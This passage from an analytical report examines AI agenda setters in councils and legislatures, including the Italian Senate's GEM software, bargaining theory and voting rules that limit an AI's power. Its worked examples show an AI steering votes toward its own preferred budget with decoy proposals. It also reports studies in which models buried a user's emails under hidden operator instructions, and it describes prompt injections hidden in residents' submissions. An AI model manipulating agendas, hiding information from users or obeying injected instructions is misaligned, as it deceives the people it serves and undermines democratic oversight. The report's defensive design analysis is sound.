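The order matters because the Senate does not vote on every amendment. Once it adopts one, it drops any others that the adopted one contradicts or already covers. Suppose the example council voted on amendments to its current budget, (20,20), one at a time, and adopting one ruled out the rest. The proposals (35,35), (25,5) and (5,25) each beat the current budget, so with short-sighted members the first to come up wins, and a clerk who chose the order could decide which of the three that was.

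Bentham's principle removes that choice. The squared distance from (20,20) is 450 for (35,35) and 250 for each of the other two, so (35,35) comes first and wins no matter who runs the software. This suits B and C better than A, but the council can see the bias in advance, and the software cannot reverse it at the next meeting.

The rule still leaves some discretion. If nobody had submitted (35,35), the other two amendments would tie, and whoever broke the tie would decide between transport and parks. The rule also doesn't restrict drafting. An AI that could submit its own amendment would propose (28,0), whose squared distance from the current budget, 464, is just enough to put it ahead of (35,35). A and B would pass it.

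The software's influence also depends on how it measures distance. Judging how much an amendment changes the meaning of a text usually takes more discretion than checking whether it deletes a paragraph. Verrigno reports that the software in Italy's other chamber, the Chamber of Deputies, ranks amendments by their semantic distance from one another. Officials can reorder them when the comparison of wording doesn't reflect a proposal's purpose. That software has more room to influence the result than GEM does, even though their rules sound similar.

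People also keep discretion that the software lacks. Article 102 lets the Senate's President change the order "for the economy and clarity of the vote". In the IPU scenario, officials adjust GEM's order in light of political considerations, and can change the criteria and recalculate. An auditor should therefore compare the order the software proposed, the order the officials approved and the order the chamber used. The scenario also counts a small number of manual changes as a success. That is a fair test of accuracy, but the number would also be small if officials had stopped checking.

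According to Verrigno, those checks matter because a wrong order could let the Senate adopt a conflicting amendment too early, and a senator could then lose a vote that the rules guaranteed. Verrigno thinks losing that vote might limit a senator's constitutional power to propose amendments, perhaps more seriously than the procedural violations that members already take to the Constitutional Court.

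GEM's companion, Similis, groups near-identical amendments. The Senate built it in 2021 with Italy's National Research Council. It measures how similar the texts are and marks each group with a colour, so officials don't have to compare every amendment with every other. Under the Senate's rules, identical amendments share one debate and one vote. Araco and colleagues report that Similis works well on short amendments with many words in common and less well on long or varied ones, so the Senate has tried a version based on a language model. Either version could group an amendment proposing a rise of 20 with one proposing a rise of 60, so officials can use the groups to decide where to look, but the groups shouldn't replace separate votes.

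### When members can generate amendments

In September 2015 GEM, still experimental, faced 82,730,460 amendments to a constitutional reform bill, all submitted in one day. Verrigno attributes them to Senator Roberto Calderoli of the Northern League, whose party colleague Jonny Crosio had designed the program that wrote them. Such a program changes one word or punctuation mark at a time in a starting text. At one minute per amendment, the Senate would have needed about 156 years to get through them.

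GEM sorted them all in three days. Senate President Pietro Grasso then refused almost all of them, because examining them would have set a precedent for blocking parliament indefinitely. Grasso decided which amendments reached a vote, and the software had no part in that decision. Now that any member can produce amendments in bulk, a council should settle in advance who decides which ones reach a vote and on what grounds.

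One possible ground for rejecting amendments is that a machine wrote them. Verrigno considers software that would detect such amendments, but warns that rejecting them would remove the protection that obstruction gives a minority. It would also punish a member who had only used AI to tidy the wording of a serious proposal. The Sicilian regional assembly used a better test in December 2023, when an opposition group generated many budget amendments that differed only by a synonym or a phrase. Officials spotted the near-duplicates, and the committee's chair rejected them because they changed nothing of substance. That test applies equally to amendments written by hand.

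### What it knows about the votes

GEM sorts amendments by what they would do to the text, so a forecast of the vote would not change the order. The Senate is testing another tool that lists each amendment with its signatories, their party, its subject and a summary. This helps a senator with hundreds of amendments to read, but the same data could be used to start forecasting the vote. A council should ask which data each part of a system can access, as well as what each part is for.

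Language models can already fill gaps in what an agenda setter knows. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports an experiment in which volunteers, during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, chose between pairs of policies drawn from 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six models on some of these choices and had them predict the rest. The models tended to predict individual choices more accurately than a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left or right always choose the proposals of their own side's candidate. Adding the models' predictions to a random sample of voters also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone.

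An agenda setter who wants to split a majority needs to know where people disagree with their party, and the models predicted some of these disagreements. However, they predicted the preferences citizens stated, and legislators who vote in public also have to consider leaders and donors. The models were also small or early, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5, so the results probably understate what current systems can do.

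Missing information makes an agenda harder to compute. Bredereck and colleagues' fast algorithm for ordering a fixed list assumes that the agenda setter knows every ranking. They proved that when parts of the rankings are missing, checking whether an option can still win is computationally hard under both the amendment and successive procedures. Checking whether it is certain to win is hard under the amendment procedure but easy under the successive one.

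The hardness result gives a small council little protection. "Hard" here means that no known method is quick on every large case, but with three members and five proposals, a computer can try every possibility. An AI with a forecasting model also doesn't need to know the rankings for certain. It can generate a thousand plausible sets of rankings, run the fast algorithm on each, and choose the order that succeeds most often.

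Errors in the forecast are a better protection. The AI's route to (80,0) began with (38,38), which B prefers to the default only if B's two ideal figures add up to more than 58. The AI forecasts B's ideal as (60,0). If that is off by just 3 thousand and B really wants (57,0), B votes with A and the first proposal fails. The next two also fail, because each faces the default instead of the policy it was meant to beat, so the default stays in place.

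### Whether it can adapt after each vote

The default is safe in that case only if the AI has fixed its agenda in advance. With real-time control, the AI learns from the defeat that it misjudged B and proposes a slightly smaller change. The table gives the squared distances with B at (57,0).

| Proposal | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (20,20) | 800 | 1769 | 2000 | |
| (38,38) | 2888 | 1805 | 1928 | fails, only C in favour |
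| (36,36) | 2592 | 1737 | 1872 | passes with B and C |
| (36,−34) | 2452 | 1597 | 10132 | passes with A and B |
| (80,0) | 6400 | 529 | 10000 | passes with B and C |

The wrong forecast uses up one vote. A council judging a system that learns from results should therefore consider how many attempts the system gets as well as how accurate its first forecast is.

GEM has no such second attempt. It proposes an order before voting begins, and the Senate's President decides on any later changes. Officials are testing a generative tool that works out what the final text would be if an amendment passed, and which later amendments would fall as a result. This would help all senators look ahead if they could see the results before the vote, but if only the person who controls the order could see them, it would help that person steer the outcome.

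Some AI systems have a chair that responds to the discussion as it unfolds. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) studied committees of five language-model agents that argued for 20 rounds over policy questions with three options. They repeated each discussion and measured how quickly the runs drifted apart. In one scenario with identical models, the gap between runs grew by about 2% a round when the agents had no roles and by about 6% with roles. When the researchers removed the roles one at a time, the drift fell most without the chair, whose job was to draw the arguments together. Removing the chair reduced the drift in all five scenarios where they tested it, but the evidence was strong in only two.

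This experiment measured instability. The chair had no favourite outcome and did not choose proposals in response to votes, so the result is not evidence that AI chairs steer committees. The result still matters to anyone who audits them. In a separate test on their own hardware, Shimao and colleagues set up the committees so that the same input always gave the same discussion. When they reworded or reformatted the scenario without changing its meaning, the final decision often changed.

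Reversing a submission to test an AI filter also changes its wording. If the AI accepts one version and rejects the other, the cause may be bias or sensitivity to wording. The auditor should reword each version in perhaps twenty ways that keep its meaning, then compare the two versions' acceptance rates. A designer can also reduce the sensitivity. In a test of four scenarios, runs drifted apart more slowly in every scenario when the agents kept fewer earlier arguments in memory.

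### What it is trying to achieve

GEM's only aim is to apply Article 102 correctly. A language model that acts for one side has a different aim, and Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested how well one pursues it. (This is Fuad Ali, not the Ali of the theorem on real-time control.) In the main experiment, the model Qwen3-Next-80B played three representatives, each with instructions to get the best payoff for its own group. Each of the 60 games had four steps:

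1. All three groups' payoffs under four plans were known. One plan was the fallback. Another paid the proposer most but left one group worse off than the fallback. The other two were better than the fallback for everyone.
2. The representative of the group at risk publicly requested a plan.
3. The proposer chose one plan to put to a vote.
4. All three voted. If anyone voted no, every group got the fallback.

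The first game of the set shows what usually went wrong.

| Plan | Proposer | Group at risk | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the group at risk | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The group at risk voted no, so everyone got the fallback. The proposer ended with 41, but it could have had 57 by offering the other compromise, which would have left all three groups better off. In the theory of take-it-or-leave-it offers, a selfish proposer should choose that compromise.

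Ali ran each game with two copies of the proposer. Both received the payoffs, the request, and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes. One copy also received the number of groups that would gain under each plan. The table shows what each copy offered.

| Plan offered | Without the count | With the count |
|---|---|---|
| The requested compromise | 4 | 17 |
| The other compromise, better for the proposer | 2 | 14 |
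| The plan that hurt the group at risk | 54 | 29 |

Every compromise passed, and the group at risk vetoed every plan that would have hurt it. The groups therefore reached a mutually beneficial agreement in 6 of 60 games without the count and in 31 of 60 with it, a difference of 42 percentage points (95% interval 19 to 59). In an earlier set of 60 games, where only one copy got the reminder about three votes, agreements rose from 1 to 37.

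The proposer could have worked out the count from the payoffs, so the count's effect suggests that the proposer failed because it didn't consider how the others would vote. Even with the count, it made the offer with the highest payoff for itself in only 14 of 60 games. Choosing a plan at random would have put a compromise to a vote half the time, about as often as the proposer did with the count. The group at risk asked for a compromise in every game, so always putting its request to a vote would have meant a vote on a compromise in all 60.

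The proposer still did harm despite its poor strategy. In a separate study, Ali had GPT-4.1 play 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, each under two message conditions. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 final offers passed, and all 15 left a group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both helped everyone. The proposer's failures prevented deals under unanimity, but under majority rule it could ignore one group and still win.

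In a follow-up, GPT-4.1 was shown how many groups gained from each plan and how many votes the plan needed, and was told to assume that groups vote for gains and against losses. Its rate of choosing the highest-paying plan that could pass then rose by about 32 percentage points, averaged over both voting rules. Under majority rule, that plan may hurt the third group, so a proposer that counts votes better will not necessarily make fairer offers.

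These experiments were narrow. Each study used one model in all three roles, with known payoffs, a short menu and one final offer from the proposer. Ali tested the count with actual votes only under unanimity. Its effect under majority rule, with private information or with different models in the three roles is still unknown. Both models date from 2025, and a stronger model may find its best offer without help.

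The aim can also come from an instruction that members never see. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in six settings, one of which closely resembles an AI filter. The model sorted 20 emails for a user, and hidden instructions told it that messages on one topic, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance. When the instructions also permitted manipulation, four models buried messages on that topic that the user should have seen. They did so at a rate more than 25 percentage points above their error rate on other messages. Claude, Anthropic's model, almost never buried such messages.

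A good result on one task is weak evidence of how an AI will behave on the next. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how manipulative they were in each of the first five settings, and the rankings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.055. The most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative when selling a product. In a committee choosing among four candidates, one agent had a secret tie to one of them, and its bias depended mostly on how much that candidate needed the help. A council should therefore test its AI on the kind of agenda the council uses, with the operator's full instructions in place, and include cases where the operator's favourite would lose a fair vote.

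Submitters may also try to change the AI's aim. The third part of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* studies attacks in which someone writes text that works as an instruction to the model, in order to amplify one view, suppress another or redirect a consensus statement. A resident could hide such an instruction in a proposal to the council. Keeping every submission in its original wording makes it possible to detect the instruction afterwards.

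### AI drafts and the rules for them

People now use AI to draft bills in the US Congress, without a vote to adopt it. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, relays a Politico investigation which found that congressional staff and outside groups use Claude and ChatGPT to write legislation. Four staff members involved in drafting said this was becoming routine. A person who has advised the House's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text, said the office can spend longer repairing an AI draft than it would take to write the bill from scratch.

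The office was already busy, preparing 30,494 bills in the 2023–24 Congress, nearly three times as many as members introduced. Of its 78 lawyers, 58% have been there for less than ten years. These figures suggest that reviewers have little time to check for anything beyond legal errors, so they may miss a legally sound clause that brings in a divisive second issue. The figures don't measure how much of the work comes from AI.

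The Italian Senate had a similar experience with a tool that explains amendments hardly anyone can follow because they contain so many cross-references. Araco and colleagues warn that checking the tool's output may currently take as much effort as writing the explanation by hand. Another Senate tool, still in development, suggests better wording for an amendment without changing its content. That is a sensible limit for a drafting aid, but a council would have to check that the tool stays within it.

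Parliaments are starting to write rules for AI. Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 requires human oversight of AI systems and forbids uses that would undermine the democratic conduct of political life. A 2025 survey by the Polish parliament found that 63% of the European Union's parliaments or chambers had guidelines on AI or were working on them. Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands had restricted particular AI tools in their parliaments or were about to.

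Human approval works well for GEM because an official can check its order against Article 102. An official has no such standard for judging a draft, a shortlist or a choice of offer. In Ali's games, an official who saw only the offer and the votes would conclude that the group at risk had blocked a deal, although that group had asked for a deal that would have benefited everyone. A rule on human oversight should therefore require the system to show the official the requests it received and the options it left out, as well as the proposal it recommends.

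## Share out the right to propose by lot

An official who reviews an AI's proposals still depends on the AI to write them. A council can also limit how often any one proposer gets a turn. Political scientists call the rule for choosing the next proposer a recognition rule, and the one they have studied most is a lottery.

### Buying the cheapest majority

The standard model comes from Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, who objected that earlier theories of voting rarely explained where the agenda came from. In their model, an odd number of members, n, divide a sum of money in rounds:

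1. A lottery picks one member, and everyone has the same chance.
2. That member proposes a division, which nobody can amend.
3. If a majority accepts, the members take their shares and the bargaining ends.
4. If not, the sum shrinks by a factor d, because delay is costly, and the lottery picks again.

Members care only about their own shares and get nothing until they agree. They also act the same way whenever they face the same situation, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The proposer's share then follows from what a member can expect after a rejection:

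1. Before a draw, all members have the same prospects. Since the first proposal passes, no money is lost to delay, and each member expects 1/n of the sum.
2. A member who helps to reject a proposal can expect 1/n of the shrunken sum, which is d/n of the current one. They will therefore vote for any offer of at least d/n.
3. The proposer has one vote and needs (n − 1)/2 more. The cheapest way to get them is to offer d/n to that many members and nothing to the rest.
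4. The proposer keeps 1 − d(n − 1)/(2n).

Suppose A, B and C have 90 thousand to divide and delay does not reduce its value, so d = 1. The proposer keeps 60, gives one other member 30 and gives the third nothing. Before the draw, each member has an equal chance of getting 60, 30 or 0, so each expects 30. If d = 0.9, the proposer gives one other member only 27 and keeps 63, but each member still expects 30 before the draw.

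The study notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2011) show from the formula that the proposer keeps less when members are more patient or the body is larger. With d = 1, the proposer's share is 60% for five members and just over half for 435.

The assumption that members ignore earlier rounds matters. Ali, Bernheim and Fan point out in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (2014) that if members can reward or punish one another for past proposals and votes, any division of the money can be an equilibrium. AI proposers that keep perfect records of past votes could sustain such arrangements, good or bad, more easily than people can.

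### One permanent proposer

Now suppose A makes every proposal. B and C each have an even chance of being the member whose vote A seeks, and A offers that member d times v, where v is the amount B and C each expect if bargaining continues. So v = dv/2. The only solution is v = 0, so A keeps all 90.

The result is the same if the proposer is an AI that has no vote and needs the votes of two of the three members. The equation becomes v = 2dv/3, so v is again zero. Even a unanimity rule leaves the members with nothing if delay shrinks the sum, because then v = dv. B and C can reject as many proposals as they like, but the next one will come from the same proposer and the sum will be smaller.

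We saw earlier that an agenda setter with no deadline does no better than one with a single round. The two results agree, because members who get nothing without a deal would accept almost nothing in a single round too. Ali and colleagues report that Duggan and Ma (2023) similarly found that an agent who makes all the proposals has nearly dictatorial power.

Choosing proposers by lot gives the other members something to expect if they vote no, so even a proposer who is no more generous than before has to offer enough to win the votes it needs. This is the main argument against letting one AI make every proposal.

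### Unequal chances

A council might want to give some members a better chance of proposing than others. Eraslan's *Uniqueness of stationary equilibrium payoffs in the Baron-Ferejohn model* shows that each member's expected payoff in the model is still unique when these chances differ. If members are equally patient, a better chance of proposing never lowers a member's payoff.

It may not raise it either. In the table, d = 0.9 and A gets a growing share of the draws, while B and C split the rest equally.

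| A's chance of proposing | A expects | B and C each expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 31.9 | 29.0 |
| 0.6 | 40.7 | 24.7 |
| 0.8 | 61.9 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 90 | 0 |

A member with a better chance of proposing asks more for their vote, so the others buy it less often. Up to a chance of about 0.48, this fully cancels A's advantage. At 0.5, B and C never buy A's vote, so A has nothing more to lose this way and gains from nearly every further turn. A council can therefore tolerate a proposer who gets somewhat more than a fair share of turns, but should worry about one who gets most of them.

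The same arithmetic applies to parties. If three parties vote as blocs and none has a majority, any two can pass a proposal, so each has the same bargaining power whatever its size. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* describes an experiment based on this. A lottery among individual members would give parties with 40%, 30% and 30% of the seats different chances of proposing, but according to the table the parties would still expect equal amounts.

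### When members know who proposes next

Ali, Bernheim and Fan show that if a council publishes the order of proposers in advance, perhaps to look fair, the first proposer can get everything. Suppose A is proposing and everyone knows that B comes next. C would get a turn only later, if at all, so C's vote is worth only what B would offer for it. But on B's turn, B will also know who comes next, and can get the vote of someone who isn't next. C therefore expects nothing from B and will vote for A's proposal in return for almost nothing.

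To prove it, they suppose that C could hold out for more. Say C refuses anything below 10, with d = 0.9. Then C must expect at least 11.1 in the next round. C won't be proposing then, so some next proposer must be willing to offer that much for a vote, and would do so only if they couldn't get the votes they needed for less. Some member who is not next in line must then expect at least 12.3 in the round after that. The amount keeps growing, and after 21 rounds it exceeds the whole 90, which is impossible.

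In general, the first proposer takes everything if a proposal needs q votes, fewer than all of them, and members can always rule out at least q people as the next proposer. This holds however patient the members are. Ali, Bernheim and Fan list several ordinary rules that meet the condition:

- The chair names the next proposer while calling on the current one.
- Proposers come from a short list of nominees, no longer than (n − 1)/2 under simple majority, and everyone sees the list a round ahead.
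- Three or more parties take turns, and none of them is close to a majority.
- A chair picks each proposer, but everyone knows the chair's order of preference.

Software that picks speakers by a published formula would meet this condition too. So a council that asks an AI to publish its proposals before the first vote should not also ask it to publish the order of future proposers.

Partial knowledge also helps the proposer, but less. In a council of three very patient members, the proposer expects 60 of the 90 if nobody knows anything about the next draw, and 70 if everyone learns that a particular member won't be next. In a large body of patient members under simple majority, the proposer keeps half if nobody can be ruled out, 60% if members can rule out a quarter of the body, and 75% if they can rule out 40%.

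To avoid this, the council can hold each draw in front of the members, and only after the previous proposal has failed. It can also let members amend proposals. Ali, Bernheim and Fan study a version in which one or more members, picked at random, must either send the proposal to a vote or offer an alternative. Even if everyone knows the next proposer and amenders in advance, the first proposer has to share with anyone who could amend the current proposal.

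| Members who can amend (d = 0.9) | Proposer keeps | Each amender gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | – |
| One | 47.4 | 42.6 |
| Two | 32.1 | 28.9 |

Letting both other members amend produces a nearly equal split, but the theory of amendments is less settled than the rest. In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, Britz and Gersbach (2026) reexamine the version of Baron and Ferejohn's 1989 model that allows amendments, and find longer delays and less equal divisions than Baron and Ferejohn predicted.

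### When each result becomes the next default

In the cases so far, bargaining ended once a proposal passed. Under the amendment procedure, a proposal that passes becomes the default, and a later proposer can replace it. *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making* (Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo, 2006) finds that if enough members get to propose, the last proposer is a dictator, or nearly one, when the group is dividing money.

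In the council example, the default is (30,30,30), A proposes first, B second and C last, shares are in whole thousands, and members vote for a change only if it leaves them better off in the end. In the last round, C will win the vote of whichever of A and B has less under the default by offering that member one thousand more. If the default is still (30,30,30) in the second round, B can propose a new default that gives B 29 and A more. C supports the change because C can then win B's vote with 30 instead of having to offer 31, and A ends up with nothing.

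A foresees this and proposes (0,45,45). The proposal gives A nothing, but it makes A's vote the cheapest, and C will buy it for 1. B can't sell its vote for less, because C has to pay at least 1 for any vote. A votes for (0,45,45) because 1 is better than nothing, and C votes for it because it will end with 89. The final division is (1,0,89).

Whoever proposes last therefore does best here, whereas the first proposer did best when the order was announced and the default didn't change. A council might rotate the right to propose fairly among its members and then ask an AI to put together the final package for a vote. If that package can differ from what members have already passed, the AI has the advantage of proposing last.

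Members also set a new budget every year, and last year's division often stays in force until they agree on a new one. *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (Kalandrakis, 2001) studies three members who divide a new sum each year and choose the proposer by lottery. In the example below, members think only about the current year, and a member with nothing to lose votes yes.

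| Year | Default | Proposer | Result | Passes with the votes of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (30,30,30) | A | (60,30,0) | A and B |
| 2 | (60,30,0) | B | (0,90,0) | B and C |
| 3 | (0,90,0) | C | (0,0,90) | A and C |

From the second year on, a member who got nothing last time will vote for a proposal that offers nothing again, and the proposer takes the whole sum. If the lottery had picked C in year 2, C would have had to pay B 30 for its vote, delaying this outcome by at least a year. Kalandrakis proves that members who look ahead reach the same outcome, on average within two and a half years at most. Some even vote to give up money they already have. If two members have nothing, whichever of them proposes next can get the other's vote without paying for it, so a very unequal default is useful to anyone who may soon win the lottery.

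Over many years the lottery still treats everyone alike, because each member has a one in three chance of taking 90 each year and so averages 30 a year. But it doesn't make any single year's division fair. The results also lie outside the uncovered set, which roughly predicts committee decisions in other settings.

*Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo* (Kalandrakis 2007) extends the result to larger committees, whatever each member's chance of proposing. After the first two years, each year's proposer takes everything. A permanent proposer does so from the second year, even though members look ahead. This pattern does not hold if members value their first few thousand much more than their last, which is probably true of a department that has to pay its staff.

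The theory shows that a lottery with a changing default can lead to extreme divisions, but not that it must. *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda* (2014) gives examples with a changing default in which everyone gets a share, and one in which a member who never proposes gets everything.

The danger is specific to dividing money. Bernheim and colleagues find that the same procedure picks the stable winner when one exists, again provided that enough members can propose. According to Kalandrakis, David Baron showed in 1996 that policy on a single issue converges to the median member's favourite from any starting point. Baron and Michael Herron later used numerical calculations to study the case of three members and two issues, and found that outcomes were more central when members were more patient and had more rounds.

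### What people do in the laboratory

People who play these games share more than the theory predicts. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025), groups of three students divided a prize by majority vote. In the longest games, a group had up to three rounds and got nothing if all three proposals failed. The researchers varied what members knew about the next proposer. The table shows the first proposer's share when the group accepted the first offer. It includes only the later games of each session, when players had experience.

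| What members knew about the next proposer | Predicted share | Share at UC Irvine | Share at Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 41–44% | not tested |
| One member who would not be next | 76% on average | 41–44% | not tested |
| Exactly who | 100% | 41–44% | about 50% |

Proposers got more than an equal third, so the right to propose was worth something. In theory, knowing who would propose next should have raised the proposer's share from two-thirds to everything, but it made no difference.

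Fairness alone can't explain this, because the same kind of students were much less fair in simpler games. In one-round games, if the proposal failed, one member would get 90% of the prize and the other two 5% each. Proposers could see at once whose vote they could win with the least money. Those who offered money only to that member kept an average of 70% at Irvine and 77% at Caltech, where students score higher in mathematics. Equal splits, either among all three or between two, made up 13% of the accepted divisions in one-round games at Irvine and 81% in three-round games with a known next proposer. At Caltech the figures were 22% and 52%.

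In the two-round games, the member with the 90% fallback looked strong but would accept a smaller offer, because the other member would propose next and leave them out. At Irvine, nearly two-thirds of the offers to a single partner mistakenly went to the other member.

Agranov and colleagues conclude that people fall back on equal splits when they can't tell who is weak. Voters in the longer games also cared more about inequality, so proposers who offered one partner an equal split did nearly as well as they could. A proposer who has no idea what others will accept and expects a fifth of the prize if the offer fails should offer one partner a 60–40 split.

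AI could weaken this restraint. Software can easily work backwards through three rounds, which students find hard. A proposer with such a tool would always find the voter who would accept the least, and a voter with the same tool would learn how little they could expect by refusing. The results from the simple games suggest that many people exploit weakness once they can see it, although some voters would still turn down an insulting offer.

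Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which language models play the Baron and Ferejohn game. The closest may be Fuad Ali's bargaining study, in which one proposer made a single final offer and no new proposer was chosen if it was rejected.

### Several AI proposers

A council might enter AI systems in the draw alongside its members, or hold the draw among several AIs instead. Suppose an AI without a vote joins A, B and C, and its operator keeps whatever its proposals leave over. Members would never offer it a share, because it has no vote, and it has to win two votes where a member needs only one besides their own. Suppose the operator then adds more copies of the AI, each with its own ticket in the draw.

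When a member wins, the 90 stays among the members, who get 30 each on average. When a copy wins, each member has a two in three chance of being paid 0.9v, where v is each member's expected amount and d = 0.9. If a copy wins with probability p, then v = 30(1 − p) + 0.6pv.

| Copies in the draw | Chance that a copy wins | Each member expects | Operator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 26.5 | 10.6 |
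| 3 | 50% | 21.4 | 25.7 |
| 9 | 75% | 13.6 | 49.1 |
| Copies only | 100% | 0 | 90 |

One AI with one ticket gets much less than a quarter of the money. If nine copies of it each have a ticket, together they get more than half. If only copies have tickets, the lottery has the same effect as a permanent proposer, because a member who rejects one copy's offer can only expect the next offer to come from another copy with the same aim. The tickets should therefore go to the people or groups the AIs act for, regardless of how many agents each of them runs.

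If A, B and C each have an assistant that works for them alone, the lottery protects them as it would without AI, even if all three assistants run on the same model. But copies of one model can share faults, which drawing lots doesn't fix. They may all write one motion per budget heading, which favours A in the example council, and a hidden instruction in a resident's submission could mislead all three. To check for shared faults before it sets up the draw, the council can give every AI proposer the same past case and the same instructions. If the drafts all lean the same way, the council needs to add a different model or a member's own draft to the pool.

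A lottery also evens out only over many decisions. In a council of three, each member has a 13% chance of never proposing in five annual budgets. For a large, one-time decision, such as where to put a waste depot, the lottery gives everyone an equal chance to propose, but one member may still bear the whole burden.

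## Choose voting rules that limit an AI agenda setter

How much an AI agenda setter can get from the same three members depends on the council's voting rules. The table shows the result for A, B and C under six arrangements. If the council did nothing, it would stay at (20,20), a distance of 63 from the AI's favourite point.

| Arrangement | Result | Distance from (80,0) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI writes and orders the proposals, and members are short-sighted | (80,0) | 0 |
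| The AI fixes its agenda in advance, and members look ahead | (65,11) | 19 |
| The AI chooses each proposal in real time, and members look ahead | about (60,0) | 20 |
| Any of these, plus a final vote against the original default | about (28,0) | 52 |
| Separate votes on the total and on how to divide it | (30,30) | 58 |
| Separate votes on transport and on parks | (0,0) | 80 |

A long distance in the last column is good only if members like the result. Separate votes on transport and parks keep the result furthest from the AI's favourite, but B and C would both have preferred the default. The last two rows also assume that someone other than the AI chose the questions.

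### A final vote against the original default

Under this rule the council can amend a proposal as often as it likes, but whatever survives must then beat (20,20). The AI therefore needs two members who prefer its result to the default.

If A is in the majority, the budget must lie within 28.3 of (0,0). The closest such budget to (80,0) is (28.3,0), which is about 52 away and which B also prefers to the default. Without A, the AI needs both B and C, and C accepts only budgets within 44.7 of (0,60). The closest of those to (80,0) is about (36,33), which is 55 away. So the AI does best by proposing (28,0), just inside A's limit.

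Looking ahead does not change this limit. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2002) prove in *Democratic Policy Making with Real-Time Agenda Setting* that a final vote has the same effect as removing, before the first round, every policy that would lose it. The AI can call as many votes as it likes on the remaining policies, but none of those policies is closer to (80,0) than (28,0).

The rule still limits the AI when it adds a third issue. With real-time control over transport, parks and libraries, the AI could get as close as it liked to its favourite. With a final vote against the default, the closest it can get is 44 away, which it does by offering A about 16 for libraries and raising transport by 39.

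The drawbacks are that a bad default becomes harder to remove and opponents can use killer amendments. The rule also protects majorities but not individuals. At (28,0), the parks budget gets nothing extra, and C is 66 from its ideal point instead of 45.

This protection depends on the default. If extra spending lapsed every year, the default would be (0,0), and B and C would accept about (48,24), which is only 40 from the AI's favourite. The AI could also reach (53,20) by bringing two bills in a row, each with its own final vote against the policy then in force. To prevent this, the council should compare every bill about the same year's budget with the policy in force before the first bill.

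### A right for every member to add proposals

If any member can make a proposal at any time, the AI cannot keep the council at (80,0), because A or C will propose (20,20) again and both will vote for it. The right to propose must not depend on the AI's consent, and members who use it should not face the pressure that deters legislators from signing discharge petitions. Letting members propose freely takes up meeting time, especially once they have their own drafting tools.

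It can also fail badly if one person is sure to propose last, as when the council divided 90 thousand. Bernheim and colleagues study groups that choose among local projects, each of which benefits one member while everyone shares the cost. Suppose each of five members wants a project that is worth 120 to that member and costs every member about 20. If all five projects pass, everyone gains about 20. But if members take turns to propose, and at least four of them get a turn, only the last proposer's project survives. That member gains about 100 and the other four lose about 20 each, even though every change needed three votes.

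The argument works backwards from the last proposer. Whatever package reaches them, their best move leaves their own project and at most two others. Among those packages, their project alone beats any larger one, because at least three members gain nothing from the extra projects and would rather not pay for them. Earlier proposers can only influence which of these packages results, and the one with only the last proposer's project wins.

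A final vote between the result and doing nothing would stop this, since four members would reject the result. Bernheim and colleagues note that with such a vote, one package wins under any agenda that includes it, and that package benefits a bare majority at everyone else's expense. Banning new business near the end is a weaker remedy, and they find that it tends to produce inaction.

### Ranking all the proposals at once

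A council can avoid voting in sequence, which leaves no role for an AI that only decides the order of proposals. Members rank every proposal, including the default, and a clerk works out which would win each two-way vote. The council then uses a Condorcet method, which is any counting rule that picks the stable winner when there is one.

But an AI that writes the list keeps much of its power. Suppose the council uses the simplest such method, which picks the proposal with the most two-way wins, and the AI submits four proposals alongside the default. The table gives squared distances.

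| Proposal | A | B | C | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20,20), the default | 800 | 2000 | 2000 | (60,9), (61,10) |
| (60,9) | 3681 | 81 | 6201 | (61,10), (20,−17), (20,−18) |
| (61,10) | 3821 | 101 | 6221 | (20,−17), (20,−18) |
| (20,−17) | 689 | 1889 | 6329 | (20,20), (20,−18) |
| (20,−18) | 724 | 1924 | 6484 | (20,20) |

The proposal (60,9) comes first with three wins, although A and C both prefer the default to it. It is only 22 from the AI's favourite. The other three proposals are decoys that lose to (60,9). Two of them beat the default, and the third is a slightly worse copy of (60,9) that gives it an extra win.

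If any member had submitted (30,30), it would have beaten all five options and won. But if the AI could then add three more decoys, such as (30,−25), (30,−26) and (30,−27), (60,9) would win again, by six wins to five. The AI's deadline for adding options should therefore come before the members' deadline.

Some methods, such as the Schulze method, give no advantage to near-copies. With the table's five proposals, the Schulze method produces a three-way tie between the default, (60,9) and (20,−17), so the result depends on how the council breaks ties. Keeping the default when there is a tie would defeat the AI here, but it would also give anyone who likes the default a reason to create ties.

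Ranking takes more effort than voting on two options, and few members will rank fifty drafts carefully. Someone other than the AI should hold the ballots, as with any record of members' rankings.

### An order settled in advance

A published rule for the order of votes, like Article 102 in the Italian Senate, prevents the AI from choosing the order, but anyone who knows the rule can still draft proposals to fit it.

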